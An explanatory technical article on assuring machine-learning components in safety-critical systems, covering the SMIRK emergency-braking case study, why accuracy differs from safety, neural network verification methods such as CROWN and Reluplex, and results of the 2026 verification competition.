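# Engineering trustworthy AI: formal verification, safety engineering and validation for machine learning systems

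## Why learned components do not fit ordinary safety assurance

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and anti-lock brakes. Some of these systems are very dependable. On 2022 figures for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before meeting a fatal accident, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The software in safety-critical systems has traditionally consisted of rules that some people wrote and other people could check. Many newer systems also contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. Engineers use learned components for tasks such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image, where nobody knows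 how to write the rules. Without written rules to check, engineers lose much of their usual basis for trusting the result.

### How engineers assure conventional software

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows the usual process applied to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that automatically brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Its code, data and safety argument are open to inspection. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one and the image passes further checks, the car brakes at full power.

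Assurance begins with hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm. The SMIRK team identified two. The system might miss a pedestrian or brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. Risk combines the frequency and severity of harm. No system has zero risk, and the National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates for that use. The SMIRK team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but noted that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

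Ratings like these help determine a safety integrity level (SIL), which grades how dependable a safety function must be and how strictly engineers must develop and test it. The general scale runs from SIL 1, which might suit traffic lights, to SIL 4, for electronic flight controls. The car industry has its own version. A pedestrian detector needs a higher level if it can brake the car at full force than if it only lights a warning lamp.

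All such judgements hold for an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow: single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards, first for the whole system and then for its parts. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians, and the "only if" covers ghost braking. In conventional development, engineers refine the requirements down to code, then test single units and work up to the whole system. This process is called the V-model, after the shape of its diagram. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that aviation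 software must also be traceable in both directions. Engineers trace each requirement to code, which exposes missing functions, and trace each line of code back to a requirement that justifies it, which exposes functions that nobody asked for. Reviewers read the code, testers run it, and engineers prove some critical parts correct.

Such a proof is called formal verification. It shows mathematically that a model of a component or system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. An engineer might try to prove that the detector's network still reports the pedestrian in a given image when any or all of the pixels change by up to some small amount. Validation checks whether the specification and the finished system serve the real need. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so the system could meet them all and still hit a person lying in the road.

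### Where a pedestrian detector breaks the process

A machine learning pipeline is the series of steps from collecting data through training and evaluation to deployment and updating. The detector lacks a full specification of "pedestrian" before the pipeline starts. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) tries the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and then replaces "pedestrian" with "person" to capture what the requirement intends. The dictionary definition excludes wheelchair users, and a life-size figure on a poster looks like a person but is not one. Each rewording introduces another term that no programmer can express in pixels. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, concludes that learned components violate the V-model's assumption of a fully specified function. Practitioners work around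 the missing specification with broad targets. One engineer in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described having metrics for safety and traffic comfort that were "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

The National Academies observe that a learned component's training data are its specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Trusting the network's behaviour between the examples depends on a smoothness assumption, roughly that an input between two training images should produce a response between theirs. The choice of examples also settles questions that a written requirement would make explicit. The SMIRK team generated 4,928 simulated scenarios from eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue, where every child is a boy and every road worker is a man. Three of the eight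 figures went into the development data. The only non-pedestrian object in the development data was a cylinder, and Borg and colleagues list the weakness of such synthetic negative examples among their main lessons. The team could still trace its safety requirements as far as properties of the data, such as coverage of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres.

The trace from requirement to implementation ends at training, which adjusts the network's numerical weights until its errors on the examples become small. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million such parameters. In *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, the computer scientist Caterina Urban (2024) writes out a toy network as an ordinary program. One line multiplies the first input by −0.31 and the second by 0.99, adds the results and subtracts 0.63. A later line replaces the answer with zero if it is negative.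 A reviewer can check the arithmetic of every line without learning which requirement the line serves. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers can trace a requirement to training data and to tests, but not to the elements of the model that meet it, so they can show that single examples work but not that the general case does. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) cites a review in which about 40% of automotive software safety methods did not apply to learned models, so the majority still do. Proof also remains possible because a network, as Urban's translation shows, is still a program with an exact mathematical meaning.

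Developers evaluate a trained network on data that they kept out of training. SMIRK's final test used three figures that were new to the network, and engineers who had not helped develop the network ran it. Testers of conventional code can often group inputs that the program treats alike and try a few from each group. They cannot do this with a network, because a pass on one image does not guarantee a pass on another that looks the same. In one published example, a change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice changed the output of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, from "school bus" to "ostrich".

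Deployment brings distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A detector trained on images taken in clear daylight, for example, will eventually have to work in fog. Ideally the car would detect that it had left its operational design domain and switch the function off, but this is itself a perception task, and the component that performs it also makes errors. SMIRK uses a second network that learns to reproduce training images and treats an image as unfamiliar when the reproduction is poor. On the verification data, this check cut false detections within 80 metres, which can cause ghost braking, from 330 to 23, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, out of about 87,000.

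Retraining a learned component invalidates earlier test results because it can change every weight at once. Better detection of pedestrians at dusk, for example, may come with worse detection of children at noon. After a correction to conventional code, by contrast, reviewers can work out which functions the change could affect and repeat the relevant tests. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found no standard process for controlling risk during retraining. Yet the National Academies hold that systems on open roads need repeated retraining, because new kinds of vehicles and objects keep appearing there.

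Three research communities each have part of an answer. Formal methods researchers bring proof. Safety engineers bring hazard analysis, redundancy (several independent means of doing the same job) and the safety case, a structured argument for why a system is acceptably safe. Machine learning researchers bring the components themselves and the habit of measuring accuracy on held-out data. The National Academies say there is minimal interaction between the machine learning and safety communities, and they present this divide as their most important finding.

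### Why accuracy is not a measure of safety

Developers can usually offer held-out accuracy before any other figure. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent, while safety engineers expect critical subsystems to fail at rates below one in a billion. The National Academies consider that gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The two rates are not directly comparable, however, because the first is the share of individual images misclassified and the second is the failure rate of a whole function. Converting between them requires knowing which sequences of errors, in which situations, make the function fail.

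Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues worked out such a sequence in *The missing link* (2021) for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Its detector processes lidar (laser-ranging) data ten times a second. A tracking program keeps a record of the stopped vehicle and drops it only after nine consecutive misses. Braking must then lapse for about five more frames before a crash becomes unavoidable. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames in an approach of at most 55 frames.

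If the detector is right in 99.9% of frames, it misses 55 frames over 1,000 approaches of 55 frames each. If the misses are independent, they are spread over about 50 approaches, nearly always one per approach, and the tracker bridges each of them. The chance of 14 or more misses in any one approach is about 4 in 10<sup>30</sup>. But if one stopped vehicle in the thousand reflects the laser poorly and the detector misses it in all 55 frames, the accuracy is still 99.9% and the car does not brake. Salay and colleagues conservatively assume one approach to a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. At that rate, a detector that fails this way would cause a crash about every 500 kilometres unless something else intervened.

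It is realistic to expect errors to cluster in consecutive frames. Salay and colleagues name surface reflectance as a cause of error that persists from frame to frame, although their calculation for the stopped vehicle assumes independence. SMIRK's results also suggest clustering. Without the check for unfamiliar images, its detector missed 210 of about 152,000 pedestrian images within 80 metres, or 0.14%. If those misses were independent, about 3 of the 152,395 five-frame windows that the team examined would contain two or more, but the team found 201 such windows. Pedestrians at the edge of the picture are a likely reason, because they tend to stay there for several frames. The detector missed 165 of the 1,031 people who were only partly in view, the same number as it missed within 50 metres altogether.

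SMIRK did have a requirement limiting clustered misses, which an accuracy target alone would not do. As written, it allows at most 1% of five-frame windows to contain two or more misses. With the check for unfamiliar images switched on, 2.3% did. Borg and colleagues count the requirement as met because their verification table applies a limit of 3%.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how perception errors affect driving by feeding artificial errors to Apollo, an open-source driving program, in a simulator. When the car followed another vehicle, detecting that vehicle in a higher share of frames reduced collisions only up to about 75%, and the length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the simulated detector found the pedestrian in every frame,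 but the program repeatedly lost the link between one frame and the next. As those losses became frequent, it could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and failed to brake. The experiment used artificial errors and a single driving program, so the 75% is not a threshold for other cars. However, the results differed between the two scenes, which rules out a simple rule that scattered errors are harmless and long gaps dangerous.

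An average error rate also does not show whom the errors affect. The National Academies point out that training to minimise average error tends to produce more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. The rare cases may have the worst outcomes.

Engineers who want to rely on a learned component can draw on mathematical proof, controlled experiment and testing, statistics, field data, certification projects and expert judgement. Each supports a conclusion only under assumptions, which are often less visible than the result. For example, the figure of 4 in 10<sup>30</sup> is calculated correctly but is worthless for a car that meets a badly reflecting surface. Engineers should therefore ask what each piece of evidence shows and under which assumptions.

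## Proving properties of a trained network

A proof about a trained network is based on its weights and arithmetic, so it can cover an infinite set of inputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specified property of the network or find an input that violates it.

### The problem and three kinds of property

A trained network computes a function f. An engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a condition P on outputs. The verifier must either prove that f(x) satisfies P for every x in X or find a counterexample, an x in X whose output violates P.

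"If-then" rules fit this form directly, with X as the "if" and P as the "then". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate an aircraft component's remaining life from sensor readings. Some of the rules for these networks require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the readings fall in given ranges.

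Local robustness is defined at one input, such as a photograph. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. X is then a box around x, with one dimension per pixel value, and P is a list of inequalities, each requiring the original label to beat one of the other labels.

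Monotonicity is a property of pairs of inputs. For example, a network that estimates how many records a database query will return should give a larger estimate for a larger input. To fit this property into the form, an engineer joins two copies of the network into one network of twice the size, which takes a pair of inputs (x, x′) and outputs f(x′) − f(x). X contains the pairs in which x′ is larger than x, and P requires a nonnegative output. Katz and colleagues also joined two copies to check a stricter form of robustness that must hold around all inputs at once, but they could prove it only for small networks.

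The difficulty comes from the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is the step in Urban's toy program that replaces a negative result with zero. Many networks apply it thousands of times. A ReLU is active when it passes z on unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. If every ReLU stayed in one state, the network would be a single linear function and the check would be easy. But n ReLUs allow up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of states, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

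### Bounding the output

The following network is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

The method that needs the least computation is to carry intervals through the network, tracking the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This range for y is too wide to prove the property. For y to reach 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 2, which is impossible because h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

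Linear relaxation keeps track of how quantities depend on the inputs. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) is flat at zero up to z = 0 and then climbs to 2. A straight line joining its two ends, z/2 + 1, never falls below it. (For a range from l to u with l < 0 < u, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l).) This gives:

- h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1
- h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1
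- y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel, which intervals cannot reproduce. The bound improves from 4 to 3 but still exceeds 2.5.

CROWN, a widely used method, applies this idea to deep networks. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, replacing ReLUs with lines until the bound is a linear function of the inputs. Where a ReLU enters an upper bound with a negative weight, the method needs a line below the ReLU's graph. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to get the tightest bound. Adjusting them would not help in the example, which uses only upper lines. No upper line over that range is tighter than z/2 + 1, so any method that relaxes the two ReLUs separately cannot prove an upper bound below 3.

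Zonotopes are another way to track dependence. A zonotope is a set of points given by a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each between −1 and 1. Weighted sums preserve this form exactly, but a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative does not, so the verifier encloses the ReLU in a sloping band and adds a new noise term for the band's width. In the example, the band runs from z/2 to z/2 + 1, and the output becomes y = x₁ + 1 + e₁/2 + e₂/2, where e₁ and e₂ are the new terms, so y lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound matches that of linear relaxation, but the lower bound is worse than the 0 from plain intervals.

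### Splitting into cases

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. This is branch and bound. In the example it splits first on the sign of x₁ + x₂:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂, which intervals already limit to 2. This case needs no further split.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂, but the relaxed bound on h₂ still allows y = 3. The verifier therefore splits again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂.
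  - If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

The three final cases cover all inputs, and y is at most 2 in each, which proves y ≤ 2.5. Two ReLUs have four combinations of states, but the verifier needed only three cases because an easily computed bound settled the first without a further split. On large networks, avoiding splits in this way determines whether the method finishes. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout X is called stable and never needs a split. Splitting one ReLU can make others stable.

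The verifier can split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. For x₁ ≤ 0, linear relaxation gives y ≤ 4/3. For x₁ ≥ 0 it gives y ≤ 8/3, which is still too high, but halving the range of x₂ as well brings the bound to exactly 2.5 in both halves, just enough to prove the property. The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier based on zonotopes, split inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

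A star set resembles a zonotope whose noise terms must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which can record the case each ReLU is in. At each ReLU whose input z could be positive or negative, the exact version splits the set in two, adding "z ≥ 0" to one piece and "z ≤ 0" to the other. In the example this produces four pieces, with maximum outputs of 2, 2, 2 and 0. If a property is false, the pieces also give the full set of inputs that violate it. An approximate version is faster because it encloses the ReLU in a triangle instead of splitting the set.

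General-purpose solvers offer two further routes. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. In the example, its question is whether any x₁ and x₂ in range satisfy the network's equations and y > 2.5. A mixed-integer solver instead gives each ReLU a switch a that must be 0 or 1. For h = ReLU(z) with z between −2 and 2, the constraints are:

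- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ 2a
- h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and a = 0 forces h = 0. The solver usually begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2h ≤ z + 2, the same line that linear relaxation uses. The methods therefore combine well, because tight ranges for each z give a mixed-integer solver a much better start.

With exact arithmetic, all these methods are sound, meaning they never report a false property as proved. Intervals, linear relaxation, zonotopes and approximate star sets are incomplete, because an upper bound of 3, for example, neither proves nor refutes y ≤ 2.5. Exact star sets, mixed-integer solving and suitable SMT methods are complete for ReLU networks. So is branch and bound if it can keep splitting until every ReLU has a fixed state and then solve the remaining linear problem. Given enough time, the complete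 methods always end with a proof or a counterexample, but they may take too long to be practical. This guarantee depends on there being a finite number of linear cases, so it does not carry over to networks with smoothly curved functions such as the sigmoid.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern that certified avionics might not have enough memory for it. They explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives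 the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use.

Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad output somewhere between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues therefore built Reluplex, an SMT solver that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs directly. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU constraint. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after five attempts at repair. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often determined the state of all the others.

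Each network has 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools could handle about 20. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on between one and 45 networks each, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time in five. The 166 completed checks took about ten days of computing. Two of the properties state that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead in certain situations. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks on which they were checked, averaging about eight minutes per proof. Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, averaging 2.7 hours per proof, and timed out on the other four.

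Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned a property that the team later decided the networks did not need to satisfy. The other was a real defect in one network, which could give advice inconsistent with the lookup table when the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left". Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

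In the same experiments, proof time depended strongly on the size of X. For one of five test points, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove the network's local robustness at δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at δ = 0.1.

ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. The current version has 186 instances, because it checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. In 2026 three verifiers solved every instance within a 116-second limit, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. PyRAT proved the property about distant, slower aircraft on each of the 45 networks in under three seconds. Part of the gain comes from newer hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor (GPU). The current verifiers also settled the one property that Reluplex could not resolve at all, that a certain network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation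 is large. The property is false, and the fastest verifier found a counterexample in less than half a second.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Tool developers and other researchers propose the benchmarks, and the participants vote on them. In 2026 the regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for, with 3,373 instances on 467 networks. An extended track had another 245 instances.

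The organisers ran thirteen tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and ten of the teams chose a machine with a GPU. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time carried no penalty. When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply an input that caused it. The organisers then rescaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, which gave the smallest benchmark, with 12 instances, the same weight as the largest, with 1,080.

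The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 out of 2,400. It combines linear relaxation on a GPU with branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer solving for some smaller networks. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers built with an AI coding agent, came second and solved 3,108. PyRAT solved 2,679, and NeuralSAT, an SMT-style tool, solved 2,637.

An instance counts as solved whether the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample. Of the winner's 3,164 answers, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. Almost a third of the regular instances came from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and the winner solved all of them. Without that benchmark, the share it solved falls to 91%.

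SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much case splitting contributes. It first looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, which repeatedly nudges an input to bring the output closer to a violation. If that fails, it tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a GPU and obtained results on fewer benchmarks, so splitting does not explain the whole gap. Still, the pattern suggests that violations are often easy to find and that most of the effort goes into proving that none exist.

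### Why a small network can be harder than a large one

The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million in VGG16, an image classifier with about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. The winner solved all 18 instances on VGG16 but 123 of 200 on vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters. The table compares these benchmarks with six others. Its 2026 results come from Ladner and colleagues, and its 2025 results come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

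| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
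| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

VGG16 and the transformers can't be compared fairly. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per instance for VGG16 but was 100 seconds for the transformers. Some VGG16 properties let only one pixel vary, although others let all of them vary. The transformer benchmark also excludes every image that a CROWN-like method could easily verify, so its 200 instances are deliberately hard.

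CIFAR-100 is a better comparison. Its networks have the same number of inputs as the transformers and the same 100-second limit, and its makers also removed the images that CROWN could verify. They kept some images with counterexamples, and in 2026 the winner found counterexamples for 33 of them. It proved 127 of the other 167 instances, or 76%, compared with 62% for the transformers, even though the CIFAR-100 networks have roughly 40 times as many parameters. The two benchmarks also differ in training and images, but the result suggests that the transformers' architecture makes them harder to verify. A transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes scores through softmax, a curved function that turns them into weights adding up to one. Straight lines enclose these operations less tightly than they enclose a ReLU, and splitting never reduces the operations to a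 finite set of linear cases. The benchmark's transformers are already simplified, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. No other tool produced a counterexample, so the organisers counted the answers as correct. But the benchmark's makers had removed the images for which a strong attack could find a violation, so a mistaken proof would be hard to catch.

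The number of inputs matters because it determines whether splitting the input ranges is practical. Halving each range once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 2<sup>3,072</sup> boxes for a small colour image. The lattice networks in the table have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every instance. Many of those parameters are zero, which also helps. Low input dimension also makes some image generators tractable. One benchmark contains generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs, and the winning tool solved 20 of its 21 instances.

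A property can be hard to prove even when the network has few inputs and parameters. The smallest network in the table models a drone together with its controller. The task is to prove that the drone settles into a stable state from any starting point in a region, by showing that a quantity resembling energy keeps falling. The property holds in 68 of the 80 instances. The winner and Vibecheck proved all 68, and no other tool proved any.

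ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has fewer stable ReLUs, which forces the verifier to make more splits. In 2025 the winner solved 78% of the instances that ReluSplitter's developers submitted. In 2026 it solved all 120, while PyRAT solved 94. Since the function does not change, the difficulty of a proof depends partly on how the network is written. Training also affects the difficulty, because some methods produce networks with tighter bounds.

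α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 regular-track instances (95%) in 2025 and 94% in 2026. The totals are not directly comparable, because the 2026 track had eight more benchmarks, including the vision transformers. On the 16 benchmarks that appeared in some form in both years, its share rose from 95.4% to 96.5%, mostly because of CIFAR-100. Some benchmarks draw new instances each year, so a difference of two or three instances means little. Results on the vision transformers did not improve.

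Other tools improved more. On a benchmark of networks for database and video-streaming software, PyRAT went from solving 40 instances to solving 163 out of 194, although it had also moved from a machine without a GPU to one with one. The number of tools with results rose from seven to thirteen.

An engineer therefore learns little about a new network from the overall 94%, which depends on the benchmarks that researchers proposed and voted for. They included some for realism, some for difficulty and some only to test the verifiers. Parameter count alone is also a poor guide. Before counting on a proof, the engineer would do better to look for a benchmark with a similar architecture, number of varying inputs and kind of property, and then try a verifier on the network itself.

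## What a proof about a network does not establish

A proof about a network, such as one in a pedestrian detector, covers only one set of inputs and one condition on the outputs. It usually applies to an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, and it is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. For many properties, the verifier produces no result because the computation takes too long.

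### Why some proofs are out of reach

Katz and colleagues argued that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Their proof had errors, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one would yield a fast method for all. The best known is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a Boolean formula makes the formula true. Any such formula can be translated into a network, so a fast and complete verifier would also solve satisfiability quickly.

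Take the formula "(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C)". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network consists of these parts:

- "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- The output y adds up the bracketed clauses, so y = 2 when both are true.
- Each input a also gets a check, ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½, which is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1.

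The checks matter because a network accepts any real number as input. In the original proof, the check let through every value between 0 and 1. With the repaired check, an engineer can use a verifier to try to prove that no input makes all the checks 0 and y equal to 2. Here the property is false because A = 0, B = 1, C = 0 is a counterexample. If no choice of true and false values satisfied the formula, the property would be true.

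Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Sälzer and Lange show that it is in NP by guessing the state of every ReLU, which leaves a linear problem that standard methods solve quickly. The question stays hard even when the network's shape is restricted. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for deep networks only four neurons wide.

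The NP-completeness theorem concerns the worst case, so an engineer cannot use it to predict whether a particular network will be hard to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random formulas in a similar way, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### The limit on relaxation

Relaxation without splitting is fast, so researchers asked how tight it could become. In the worked example of the previous section, the true maximum of y is 2. The best upper bound was 3 for any method that encloses each ReLU separately as a function of its own input z. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved a general version of this limit. Intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and several methods that start from a different formulation of the problem can do no better than the tightest convex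 enclosure of each ReLU taken by itself. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

To learn how much the limit matters, the team computed this best possible relaxation on a range of networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. One network classified handwritten digits, and each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact solver showed that the network was wrong, or could be made wrong, on between 4.2% and 5.8% of test images. The best relaxation could only prove that this share was at most 10.0%, and a fast existing method could only prove that it was at most 13.4%. At least 4% of the images were therefore robust, but no method of this kind could prove it. The gap was smaller for networks trained using a relaxation.

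*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the limit by bounding a ReLU's output in terms of the individual values that feed it, instead of only their sum z. In the worked example, x₁ is at most 1, so h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the exact answer, without splitting.

A relaxation can also treat several neurons together, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that its bounds can still be loose. In their example, the first layer can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Since (1, 1) lies halfway between two possible outputs, every convex enclosure of the layer's outputs contains it. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair that can occur but 0 at (1, 1). A relaxation that works layer by layer therefore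 cannot prove a lower bound above 0. For other networks, the error can be arbitrarily large even if the relaxation treats any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them.

Mao and colleagues, whose proofs are computer-checked, also describe two ways around this limitation. One is to rewrite the network as an equivalent one whose relaxation is exact, but their construction requires knowing the exact bounds in advance. The practical way is to split the problem into cases, as the leading verifiers do, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

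### Which images a proof covers

Local robustness is the property usually proved for image networks. If each value in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image may move up or down by one of its 256 levels, the resulting box contains about 10<sup>1,465</sup> images. That is far more than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person. The box may contain no other image that the camera will ever take. For example, it excludes the same scene at dusk. It also excludes the same pedestrian one pixel further to the left, because that shift changes some values by many levels at edges, such as where a dark coat meets a bright wall.

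An engineer would prefer to prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever one is in view, but that proof requires a formula for the set of images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody has one. A proof of local robustness avoids this problem by showing only that the network gives the same label to a single image and to slightly altered versions of it. The proof doesn't establish that the label is correct. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original image, it can be proved to miss the pedestrian in the altered versions too.

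Verification also requires choosing a condition on the outputs. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. Its property holds if the network still predicts at least one box for the original object with enough confidence. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tool proved this for 66 of 72 instances. The property limits missed objects but allows any number of false detections, so it would not address SMIRK's ghost braking.

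Several other benchmarks try to describe changes that carry meaning:

- **Camera motion.** MetaRoom uses detailed three-dimensional scans of indoor rooms to work out how each pixel varies as the camera moves or turns slightly. The winning tool solved 99 of 100 instances, 93 of them proofs. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 70 km/h covers in about half a microsecond. The proofs assume that the scan is accurate and nothing in the room moves. The benchmark also gives each pixel its own range, so the box includes images that no camera movement could produce.
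- **Learned distortion.** Another benchmark joins a digit classifier to a generator, a network trained to draw images, which slants a given digit by varying amounts. The verifier checks the classifier on everything the generator can draw within a set range. Six tools solved all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples.
- **Generated runway views.** A third joins an image generator to the controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. The property requires the steering output to stay close to a simple linear model. Nine tools solved all 60 instances.

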